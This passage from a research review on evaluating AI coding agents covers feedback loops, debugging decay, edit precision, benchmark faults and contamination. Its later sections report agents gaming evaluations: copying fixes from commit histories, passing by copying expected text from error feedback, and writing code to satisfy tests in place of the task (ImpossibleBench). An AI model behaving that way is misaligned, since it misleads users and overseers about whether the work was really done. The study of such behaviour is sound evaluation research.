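Some of the extra turns went into getting the format right. To change a line, the model must first copy it exactly, and one wrong space makes the harness reject the patch. The share of tasks with a patch the harness could apply rose from 34.3% to 57.1%. Formatting was not the only obstacle, since none of the 72 patches applied at the lower rate (34.3% of 210 tasks) was correct.

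The tests are a more serious weakness. Many functions in this software need a live network connection, so for 142 of the 210 tasks the test searches the source code for the expected fix instead of running the function. In one task, it looks for the text `GNbId != nil`, which checks that a value exists before the program uses it. Different code that does the same job would fail. The feedback also seems to come from the tests that determine the score, so if an error message includes the missing text, the model can pass by copying it.

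Chen and colleagues conclude that feedback raised success from 0% to between 10% and 30%. The 30% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4, which they never tested in single-turn mode. They also didn't give Qwen3.5-Flash five fresh attempts at each task, so the effect of feedback can't be separated from the effect of having more tries.

### Better tests, better repairs

*ExecCritic* offers the most direct evidence on what makes feedback useful, because it holds the repairing model fixed and changes only the source of the tests. One agent reads the issue and the faulty code and writes a test without seeing any patch. The harness accepts the test only if the faulty code fails it, and then freezes the test. A second agent writes a patch. If the patch fails, this agent sees the test's output but not the test, and can revise the patch up to five times. The harness submits the first patch that passes.

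In an example from Django, a web framework, the first patch checked the type of `real_apps` only if Python counted its value as true. Python counts an empty list as false, so an empty list was not checked. The frozen test failed because it used an empty list, and the agent then corrected the condition.

A test that fails on the faulty code can still check for the wrong behavior. Tao and colleagues therefore measured how often a test failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix ("valid" in the table). The other columns show the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each repairing model solved. "Trained Qwen" refers to two versions of the open model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, one trained further to write tests and the other to make repairs.

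| Source of the test | Valid tests | Qwen repairs | Trained Qwen repairs | GPT-5.6 Sol repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 | 68.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 | – |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 | 85.7 |
| The benchmark's fail-to-pass tests | – | 69.4 | 77.6 | 89.7 |

Qwen's own tests lowered its score by 3.9 points, while tests from GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 4.1. The score can fall only if a test rejects a correct patch and the agent then breaks it, because when a test is too lenient, the harness submits the patch that the agent would have submitted anyway.

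Training the test writer nearly tripled its share of valid tests and turned the loss into a gain. The training rewarded tests that accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. With both the test writer and the repairing agent trained, the score reached 72.6%, 11.4 points above the original model without a test. Training the repairing agent improved its first patches and added 7.1 of those points, and the tests added the other 4.3.

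Valid tests can still miss part of the problem. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.7 points from its own tests, from 61.6% to 62.3%, but 11.8 points from the benchmark's fail-to-pass tests. Tao and colleagues note that a typical Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests and a typical Verified task has one, whereas their system writes tests for a single behaviour. That would explain the shortfall, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

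The last row of the table shows how much privileged information helps. The tests in that row are part of the final grading, so the agent learns directly whether it has met some of the requirements. A user reporting a new bug would rarely have such tests.

In all of these comparisons, the system uses more computation than the baseline because it writes the test and revises its work. Revising took an average of 13 more turns in the 120 runs that needed it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but they did not try using the same computation for fresh attempts. Fresh attempts alone might produce much of the gain from the benchmark's own tests, since extra attempts accounted for most of the improvement in the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues.

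## Measuring the repair itself: attempts, edits and regressions

Two models can pass the same tests even if one corrects a single line on its second attempt and the other rewrites the whole program on its fifth. Studies that measure the number of attempts and the size of edits have found that most successful repairs come early, and that models often change much more code than the bug requires. Researchers have also tested how well agents keep their own code working as requirements change.

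### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly the gains from repeated debugging shrink. They started from a quantity defined by Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*:

Iᵢ = Sᵢ / Nᵢ

Nᵢ is the number of tasks still unsolved before debugging attempt i, and Sᵢ is the number the model solves on that attempt. If a model solves 10 of 50 remaining tasks and then 8 of the next 40, its rate, Sᵢ/Nᵢ, is 20% both times, although it solves fewer tasks the second time.

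The Debugging Decay Index fits an exponential curve to these rates:

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of debugging attempts, E₀ is the one-shot success rate, and λ is the decay rate. The number of attempts until the rate has lost θ percent of its starting value is

t_θ = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

rounded up to a whole number. The index consists of E₀, λ, t_θ and R², which measures how closely the curve fits the data.

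DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, for example, solved 75 of the 164 HumanEval problems on its first try, so E₀ is 45.7%. Its decay rate was 0.474, so E halves after 0.693/0.474 = 1.5 attempts, which rounds up to 2, and falls by 80% after 3.4, which rounds up to 4. The table shows values along the curve.

| Debugging attempt | Tasks left before it | Share solved, from the curve | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
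| 1 | 89.0 | 28.5% | 25.3 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 17.7% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 52.4 | 11.0% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 46.6 | 6.9% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 43.4 | 4.3% | 1.9 |

Adding the 75 problems solved at the start gives about 122, the number the model actually solved. More than three quarters of the repairs come from the first two attempts.

Adnan and Kuhn tested 18 models on HumanEval. The curve fitted 13 of them with an R² of at least 0.9, and these 13 lost 80% of their starting rate within two to four attempts. Each curve has at most six points, so a close fit is not hard to get. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had too few points for a curve because it solved 93.9% of the problems on its first attempt and repaired the rest almost immediately.

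Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, allowed up to four rounds of debugging on programming-contest problems and found that the gains typically levelled off after two or three. Their system generates several programs for each problem, debugs each one and then picks the best. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, went from 72.6% to 74.2% with two rounds. Most of the gains in InterCode and CIBench also came early.

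The decay rate is a poor measure of debugging skill because the curve starts with the model's success at writing programs rather than repairing them. DeepSeek-Coder's success rate drops from 45.7% on first attempts at all the tasks to 28.5% on repairs of the ones it failed. Adnan and Kuhn include this drop in their main result, that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

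A low one-shot score can make a model look better at debugging, because it leaves more failed tasks to repair. Phi-4-reasoning had a lower decay rate than Phi-4 (0.61 against 0.77) and gained 22 percentage points from debugging, compared with 10 for Phi-4. Adnan and Kuhn take this as a sign that reasoning models are better at sustained correction. But Phi-4 repaired a larger share of its failed tasks, 16 of 27 (59%), while Phi-4-reasoning repaired 36 of 67 (54%).

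### Harder tasks in later rounds

As with InterCode's later turns, the easy tasks drop out first, so a falling curve does not show that a model debugs worse with each attempt.

A hypothetical model has failed 100 tasks. On every attempt, it has a 60% chance of repairing each of 50 easy tasks and a 5% chance of repairing each of 50 hard ones. It repairs 32.5% of the tasks on the first attempt, then 21.3%, 13.3%, 8.8% and 6.7% of those that remain on the next four. Before the fifth attempt, only about one of the 42 remaining tasks is easy. An exponential curve with a decay rate of 0.42 fits these repair rates with an R² above 0.99, although the model's chance of repairing any given task never changed.

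Adnan and colleagues explain some of their results similarly, suggesting that stronger models fix more in the early attempts and so leave fewer tractable problems for later. GPT-4's gains had nearly run out by the third attempt, while those of the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lasted through the fifth. GPT-4 still finished ahead on HumanEval, with 96.5% against Qwen's 94.1%.

But selection probably isn't the whole explanation. Adnan and Kuhn also tried clearing the conversation partway through and giving the model only the original task, while keeping the total at six attempts. They restarted each of nine models at the point where its curve had lost 50% or 80% of its value. Every model did better with at least one of the two restart points than with continuous debugging. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 72.6% to 82.3%, while one model solved only one more task. The tasks left at the restart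 point were of the same kind for both methods, so harder tasks cannot explain why restarting worked better. The failed code in the prompt is a more likely cause, as in the studies of fresh sampling. The experiment doesn't show that the index identifies the best restart point, because Adnan and Kuhn did not compare these points with arbitrary ones.

S\* may also plateau because a program leaves the debugging loop once it passes the visible tests, so extra rounds cannot help a wrong program that passes them. CodeContests, one of the two benchmarks Li and colleagues used, averages two visible and 202 hidden tests per problem.

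Li and colleagues also tested whether a long record of failed attempts made the models perform worse. When they showed each model only its latest program, one of the three improved and the other two got worse.

A direct test for decay would take the tasks still unsolved after three rounds and give the model a different failed program for each, without the earlier conversation. If the model repaired these more often than it succeeded on its fourth attempt in the original conversation, the conversation history would probably be the cause of the decay. If the two rates were similar, the remaining tasks would probably be hard.

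### Planting bugs with a known repair

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures how much of a model's editing was necessary. This requires knowing where each bug is, so the researchers started with correct programs and used language models to insert bugs.

For each single-line bug, software randomly chooses whether to add, delete or change a line, which lines are eligible, and what kind of mistake to make. The five kinds include faulty checks, such as a loop that stops one item too early, and wrong use of a library. A language model then makes the change, and the researchers keep the program only if it now fails its unit tests. They also combine up to four bugs in one program, placing them at least three lines apart so that each can be repaired separately.

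When a bug covers several neighbouring lines, the software restores only some of the changed lines and reruns the tests. If they pass, the researchers discard the bug, because the recorded repair would be longer than necessary. For the longest blocks of changed lines, the researchers checked only the effect of restoring single lines.

The benchmark has two sets. PDB-Single contains 5,751 programs with single-line bugs, from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. The researchers removed another 1,838 programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly. PDB-Wild contains 484 programs with multi-line bugs, including 228 from files in real software repositories that are 110 to 1,222 lines long.

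### Edit precision and bug recall

*Bug recall* is the share of planted bugs that the model fixed. *Edit precision* is the share of its edited lines that the repair needed. In their basic form they are

recall = (1/k) × Σ Fᵢ

precision = (1/|Ê|) × Σ Fᵢ × |Eᵢ|

where k is the number of bugs, |Ê| is the number of lines the model edited, and |Eᵢ| is the number of lines in the reference repair of bug i. The sums run over all the bugs. Fᵢ is 1 if the model fixed bug i and 0 if it did not.

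To find Fᵢ, the grader takes the model's edits closest to bug i and combines them with the reference repairs of all the other bugs. If the resulting program passes the tests, the model fixed bug i. The grader can therefore credit a correct repair even when the model missed another bug and its program failed.

Suppose a program has only one planted bug, on one line. The model corrects that line but also renames a variable and reorders some working code, editing ten lines in all. The program passes its tests, with a recall of 1/1 = 1 and a precision of 1/10 = 0.1. In another program with two single-line bugs, the model fixes one by editing one line and misses the other. This program fails its tests and recall is 0.5, but precision is 1.

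A good repair may be slightly longer than the reference, so the published scores allow for some extra lines. For PDB-Single, the grader credits up to two extra lines per bug, but only if the model's repair needs them. In the ten-line example, one line is enough to fix the bug, so precision remains 0.1. If the repair needed all ten lines, the grader would credit three and precision would be 0.3.

### Similar test scores, different edits

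The researchers told every model to make minimal edits and not to write a new solution. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Set | Tests passed | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PDB-Single | 78.1 | 71.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | PDB-Single | 76.1 | 39.7 | 71.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PDB-Single | 75.7 | 71.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | PDB-Wild | 85.1 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
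| GPT-5.5 | PDB-Wild | 84.3 | 60.9 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | PDB-Wild | 75.8 | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PDB-Wild | 69.2 | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | PDB-Wild | 68.6 | 37.1 | 59.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | PDB-Wild | 43.4 | 45.7 | 62.3 |

On PDB-Single, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests almost equally often (76.1% and 75.7%), but their precision was 39.7% and 71.8%, respectively. On PDB-Wild, the newer GPT-5.5 was much more precise than GPT-5.1-Codex, but its precision was still 17 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a similar test score. Claude Opus 4.7's result should be read with some caution because the same model planted bugs in the repository files.

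GPT-5.1-Codex's recall is lower than its test score. This should be impossible if recall is measured perfectly, because a program that passes all its tests has no detectable bug left. However, the grader sometimes cannot match a heavily rewritten section with the original bug and counts the bug as unfixed, so low recall can be another sign of rewriting.

The researchers also tested repeated attempts on 500 programs. Models could make up to three revisions, seeing either only their failed programs or the unit tests and error messages as well. In both cases they passed more tests and fixed more bugs, but their precision stayed the same or fell. Fixing more bugs with the same amount of editing should have raised precision, so the models were probably editing more lines too. Claude Code, which could run the tests, had a precision of only about 50%.

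Precision also depends heavily on the instructions. When the prompt no longer asked for minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. The main scores therefore partly measure how well a model follows an instruction to leave working code alone.

### When a rewrite is a good repair

Low precision is not always a fault. The researchers inspected repairs that passed the tests and fixed every planted bug but still had a precision below 1. In 66.8% of them, the model had changed code that was already correct. Another 13.7% were correct but longer than necessary, 9.8% added a redundant safety check, which many programmers would consider reasonable, and 7.8% were complete rewrites. In the remaining 1.9%, the model had fixed a genuine bug in the original solution.

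The measure suits the benchmark's programs because they were correct before someone planted a small bug. When a model debugs its own first attempt, the whole approach may be wrong. If the model has misread the task or written a search too slow to finish in time, the right repair may be to replace most of the program. A new program sampled from scratch would have a precision close to zero on this benchmark, although it can be the better choice for a short function.

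Rewriting working code takes more work and is riskier in a large shared project, because someone has to review every changed line and other parts of the software may depend on behaviour that the tests don't cover. Programmers with more than five years of Python experience rated how targeted the repairs were, and their ratings agreed fairly well with precision (a rank correlation of 0.72). This supports using precision to measure restraint, but the raters did not assess whether restraint was the best choice.

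It's less clear how well planted bugs represent natural ones. Experts shown 200 buggy programs could tell the benchmark's programs from those in *DebugBench*, another collection, only 55% of the time, close to chance. The researchers conclude that their bugs resemble natural ones, but they also describe DebugBench as synthetic, so the experts may have been comparing two kinds of artificial bug.

Broad edits can also cause a *regression*, meaning they break something that used to work. The researchers looked at repairs that failed the tests despite containing some correct edits. In 39.2% of these, the model had fixed every planted bug but introduced a new one elsewhere.

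### Requirements that build up over rounds

Regressions matter more when an agent keeps working on the same software. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks in which a simulated user makes 5 to 15 requests, for 227 rounds in total. The agent works in one container and one conversation throughout, so it has to build on its own earlier code.

In one 15-round task, the agent writes a command-line program that processes tables of data. In round 5, the user asks it to change how the program calculates and stores checksums, which are short codes for detecting changes to files. The agent must then rename the field that holds them in round 10 and change another type of checksum in round 15. After each round, hidden tests check every requirement that still applies, so an agent can make the latest change correctly and still fail because it broke an older feature.

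A failed round ends the attempt, and all later rounds count as failed. Shen and colleagues chose this rule because later results would otherwise depend on both how well the agent repaired a broken program and how it handled the next request. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents avoid breaking their code, not whether they can recover after the grader reports a failure.

The benchmark has three main measures:

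- *MT@4* gives the agent four attempts at the whole task. For each task, it is the number of rounds passed in the best attempt divided by the total number of rounds. If an agent passes 2, 3, 6 and 1 rounds of a ten-round task, its score is 0.6. The overall score is the average over tasks.
- *SR*, the single-round score, is the share of rounds that the agent passes when the harness has completed all earlier rounds with the reference solution. The agent gets one attempt at each round.
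- *Comp* is the share of tasks that the agent completes through the final round in at least one of four attempts.

The table shows some of the 13 agents, with scores in percent.

| Agent | MT@4 | SR | Comp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 15.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.3 | 7.9 | 11.5 |
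| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.7 | 46.7 | 11.5 |

For 12 of the 13 agents, SR was 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest SR but came third on MT@4. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was the exception, scoring higher on its own code than on the reference code. Shen and colleagues point out that 60% of its failures in the full tasks came in the first round, but this would explain a low MT@4, not a low SR.

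### How much of the gap comes from the agent's own code

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to problems that build up in the agent's workspace. But the scoring rule would produce a gap even if an agent's earlier code never caused problems, because an agent that fails one round also loses every later round.

Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of passing any round, whatever code it starts from. Its SR would be 75%, but on an eight-round task, a single attempt would pass an average of 34% of the rounds before the first failure. With four independent attempts, MT@4 would be about 70%. If every attempt failed the same rounds, MT@4 would stay at 34%. The scoring rule alone could therefore account for a gap of anywhere from 5 to 41 points, a range that includes every gap from 22 to 40.

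Another of their results has the same problem. They report that agents starting from reference code could solve 57% of the failed rounds, rising from 15% in round 1 to 59% in round 7. But the calculation covers 21,234 failed rounds from 3,657 logged runs, and each run can fail only one round that it attempts. Most of these "failures" must therefore be rounds that the agents never reached. For such rounds, the share that agents can solve from reference code should be close to the ordinary SR, which was 52% to 57% in rounds 3 to 8.

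The falling success rates don't show that later rounds are harder to pass either. Averaged over the agents, at least one of the four attempts survived round 1 on 46.7% of tasks, round 3 on 26.9% and round 5 on 21.3%. Of the tasks that entered a round with a surviving attempt, the share that still had one afterward was 78% in round 2, 74% in round 3, 85% in round 4 and 93% in round 5. The rise after round 3 may be a selection effect, since strong agents and easier tasks are more likely to reach the later rounds.

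A better comparison would use only the rounds that an agent reached in its own workspace. The agent would try each round from both its own code and the reference code, with the same number of attempts from each. Any remaining difference would be good evidence that its earlier work had made the next request harder.

### How the agents failed

The failure records suggest that agents missed requirements much more often than they broke old features. A language model classified each failed round that an agent had attempted, and the researchers checked its labels. At every level of agent, 87% to 90% of failures were missed requirements, meaning the program didn't do something the user had asked for.

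Regressions and outdated behaviour were more common when the user changed an earlier request:

| Type of request | Missed requirement | Regression | Outdated behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a feature | 90.1% | 2.4% | not reported |
| Corrects earlier behaviour | 84.8% | 11.2% | not reported |
| Overturns an earlier assumption | 72.3% | 6.4% | 14.9% |

In the first three rounds, agents passed 43.2% of requests that added a feature, 31.9% of corrections and 25.0% of requests that overturned an assumption. The differences mostly disappeared in rounds 4 to 6.

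The type of failure also depended on how far an agent got. The weaker agents had 57.4% of their failures in the first fifth of a task, compared with 14.4% for the strongest. Many weak agents therefore failed before they had much earlier work for a new edit to break. Among the strongest agents, regressions were most common in round 2, where they made up 35% of failures, but that is only about 6 of 17.

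Agents averaged an MT@4 of 50.1 on the four tasks where the requirements were kept in a project file, and about 21 on the others. Being able to reread the current requirements may have helped, though four tasks are too few to separate this from differences in task difficulty.

Success also varied widely between attempts. By round 3, at least one of the four attempts was still passing in 26.9% of the agent–task pairs, but all four were still passing in only 7.7%. MT@4 counts only the attempt that got furthest, so it overstates how far a user with a single attempt could expect to get.

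## Faulty tasks, weak graders and agents that exploit the tests

A benchmark score depends on the tasks and the grader as well as the model. Half of InterCode's Bash tasks were faulty or duplicates, and stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the leading agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's original tests. Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. Agents that can run code may also find a way to pass the tests without doing the task.

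### Right answers in the wrong format

In InterCode's Bash tasks, part of the reward depends on how closely the words of the agent's output match those of the gold output. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer that fails this comparison. The instruction is to print the disk usage of the current directory. The gold command, `du -s .`, prints the size as a plain number, while `du -d 0 -h` prints it in a more readable form, such as 1.2M instead of 1200. Both commands are correct, but their outputs share little text. Commands that print the time in another format or add line numbers have the same problem.

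Westenfelder and colleagues also checked every instruction and gold command in the dataset by hand. They counted 224 pairs, although the InterCode paper describes 200. Eleven were duplicates and 102 had at least one fault, which left 111 sound pairs. The gold command was wrong in 67 pairs, the instruction was impossible or too vague in 57, and the container lacked something the task needed in 32. Some pairs had more than one fault.

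InterCode's check could not find gold commands that ran but did the wrong thing. A task with such a command penalises an agent for following the instruction. In Try Again episodes, an agent could still use the running reward to move towards the faulty gold answer, so it's hard to say how much these errors lowered the published scores.

The researchers repaired 82 pairs and removed 20 others along with the duplicates, leaving 193. They report writing 117 new pairs to reach a total of 300, but 193 plus 117 is 310. They also fixed a fault in the reset script that let the agent's file system differ from the gold command's. Creating and checking the new dataset, called InterCode-ALFA, took more than 100 hours.

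### A language model as the judge

InterCode-ALFA also replaces the word comparison with a GPT-4 judge. The harness runs both commands, and GPT-4 uses the instruction, the commands and their outputs to decide whether the commands are equivalent. Westenfelder and colleagues tested this judge and several alternatives on 300 equivalent pairs and 300 non-equivalent pairs.

| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted | Overall accuracy |
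|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, without running the commands | 51% | 76% |
| Word comparison of the outputs | 65% | 82% |
| Embedding comparison of the outputs | 83% | 90% |
| GPT-4, with the outputs | 91% | 95% |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so two differently worded outputs can still count as similar. The word comparison in this test accepted a similarity of 0.75, while InterCode's Success Rate requires 1, so InterCode's rule would reject at least as many correct commands.

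The 95% figure probably overstates how well GPT-4 would judge real attempts. To make the non-equivalent pairs, the researchers matched each command with one from an unrelated task ten rows away. It's easy to tell a disk-usage total from a list of files. A model's wrong answer, such as a file count that leaves out hidden files, is often closer to the right one. The experiment didn't test such near misses.

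A model judge also costs more to run, and its verdicts can vary, so the researchers recommend several runs. They used the cheaper embedding method for their own comparison of 11 models. Because the agent's output becomes part of the judge's prompt, a persuasive but false explanation could affect the verdict.

### One set of tasks, several denominators

InterCode's Capture the Flag set shows how much a score can change when researchers repair the tasks and the harness. Its 100 tasks come from picoCTF, a high-school-level security practice site. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. Its answer must match the flag exactly, so the grader doesn't have to compare differently worded answers.

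In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) excluded 15 tasks that their agents could not solve as published. Twelve relied on unavailable internet resources, two required the model to see images, and one depended on information from a website that had since changed. They also corrected the format of one flag. Two of the remaining 85 tasks are identical, but they kept both for consistency with earlier studies.

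Their first harness followed InterCode's Try Again method and allowed ten turns per task. It showed the model only its last five turns and cut each output to 500 characters. Agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The researchers raised the turn limit to 12 and eventually to 30. They also gave the model its full history, allowed outputs of up to 3,500 characters, installed programs that models had tried to use, and required the model to write its commands in a fixed format.

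By December 2024, their best agent had solved 81 of the 85 tasks (95%), counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. GPT-4 had solved 40 of 100 in the original study. An agent called EnIGMA had solved 72 of 100, and Google DeepMind had reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0.

These percentages are not comparable. If the 15 excluded tasks were also impossible for EnIGMA, it would score 85% on the other 85, and more than half of the apparent gap between it and the new agent would disappear. The number of attempts also affects the score. With the ten-turn harness, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 53 in ten. The number of tasks in the DeepMind study is uncertain too, because the exclusions that Turtayev and colleagues list for it would leave 78, not 81.

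The researchers then changed one part of their best set-up at a time:

| Change | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| No added programs | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| InterCode's original way of reading commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 |

With the original way of reading commands restored, the agent solved eight fewer tasks, almost as large a drop as from switching to a smaller model. A low score on the original harness could therefore reflect badly formatted commands as much as weak problem-solving. The differences of three or four tasks could be due to chance.

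Researchers still use the set. Nordio and Lotto (2026), in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, ran small Gemma 4 models in a harness that lets the agent submit again after a wrong flag, or give up. One model solved 25% of the tasks in a single run and 41% in at least one of five runs. These figures can't be used to compare the model with the 2024 agents, because the harness and stopping rule were different.

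One remedy is to reproduce a known score before publishing a new one. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety first checked that its set-up reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. It also fixed faults in the evaluation software and documented its hardware. Reproducing a score takes computing time for a result that is already public, and it can only show that two set-ups agree for one model.

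### Tests with unstated requirements

SWE-bench's hidden tests can reject correct patches for reasons unrelated to formatting. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

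The most common fault was a *narrow* test, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, which requires a particular implementation. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue does not mention. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the test runs. Another 18.8% of the tasks had *wide* tests, which check behaviour outside the description. For one task, the developers fixed three issues together and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

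OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If agents needed inside knowledge to pass any of those 82, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best models scored 95% or more by June 2026. If those scores cover all 500 tasks, each model passed at least 475, including at least 57 of the faulty ones.

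OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and memory is one possible explanation. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly stated that the parameter was introduced around Django 4.1. Some of the other faulty tasks may be difficult but possible to solve by guessing.

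The review of SWE-bench Pro used models to reduce the manual work. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents that could run the code then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 tasks (27.4%) broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%) broken. Neither count includes faults that the filter missed. The engineers' work alone required 1,430 reviews, which shows why few benchmarks get such an audit.

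*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its author audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found overly lenient tests to be the most common fault. One task requires that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. The audit also found a task whose tests copy an old bug and expect "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", so a correct program fails. OpenAI's engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. Both audits found the benchmark unreliable, but they differ on the main reason.

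### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench grades a patch with only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on three tools' patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the official fix passed. Counting them as failures lowered the scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Running all of the existing tests takes more computing time but doesn't require writing new ones.

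It can't catch faults that the developers' tests also miss. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore used language models to write new tests in two stages. In the first stage, a model writes tests from the issue, the official fix and the original tests, and loosens any that depend on details of the official fix. The software then finds lines that the fix affects but no test has run, and the model writes tests to reach them.

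In the second stage, a model writes *mutants*, variations of the official fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves the same as the official fix. A model then adds a test to catch any wrong mutant that passes the new tests, and loosens any test that a correct mutant fails.

Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. They then regraded 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

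Whether all 2,184 patches were wrong depends on the new tests. In one Django task, the patch passes a database password to a function that accepts only text. The original test uses a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting other types to text. The new test uses a password that isn't text, and those patches fail. Crashing on a numeric password is a real fault, but the researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so the new test could count as wide under OpenAI's definition. Stricter tests can therefore catch more wrong patches but also reject some reasonable ones.

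### Solutions in the training data

Benchmarks built from public code can also test what a model remembers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, described the issue and reproduced the exact change that fixed it. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that helped their scores.

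In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect by disguising the repositories. Their system rewords the issue, renames files and functions, reorders the functions within each file, and rewrites code near the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They kept an altered version of the code only if the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

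The disguise lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguise didn't lower success rates, although the agents needed more steps. This makes it less likely that the scores fell simply because the disguise made the tasks harder. Some of the drop may still come from losing the benefit of knowing a famous project well, rather than from losing the memory of a particular fix.

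The researchers also tested recall directly by showing each model a task's ID and parts of its issue but no code. Every model produced task-specific details for more than 65% of tasks. That includes cases where the model named only an affected file or function, which it might have worked out from the issue. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% for files outside it. The models Chen and colleagues tested also recalled part of the actual patch or tests for more than 18% of tasks, which is stronger evidence.

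Older benchmarks have the same problem. A 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), found that models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some base models could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers before any further training. Giving those answers no credit changed the ranking of the models. A developer who starts from a public base model can therefore inherit leaked questions and answers without adding any test data.

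OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), left the flagged problems out of its headline figures. Ganhotra objects that laboratories mention memorisation in footnotes but keep publishing the scores. He proposes that every leaderboard include an "audit trail" with the results of manual reviews, any unstated requirements, checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so other researchers can't use them to calculate such a score.

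Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE without describing how it had chosen or reviewed the tasks.

An agent can also find an existing solution during the episode. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Removing later commits from the container would prevent this. Blocking internet access would stop an agent from looking up the fix online, but it would also stop the agent from reading documentation, which programmers normally do.

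### Tests that contradict the task

An agent that sees the tests can write code to satisfy them instead of the instruction. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often this happens by changing tests so that no correct program could pass. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, and made two versions of each:

- In the *one-off* version, one test expects a wrong answer. If the task implies that f(2) is 4, for example, the test expects 5.
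- In the *conflicting* version, the tests contradict each other, for example by expecting f(2) to be both 4 and 5.

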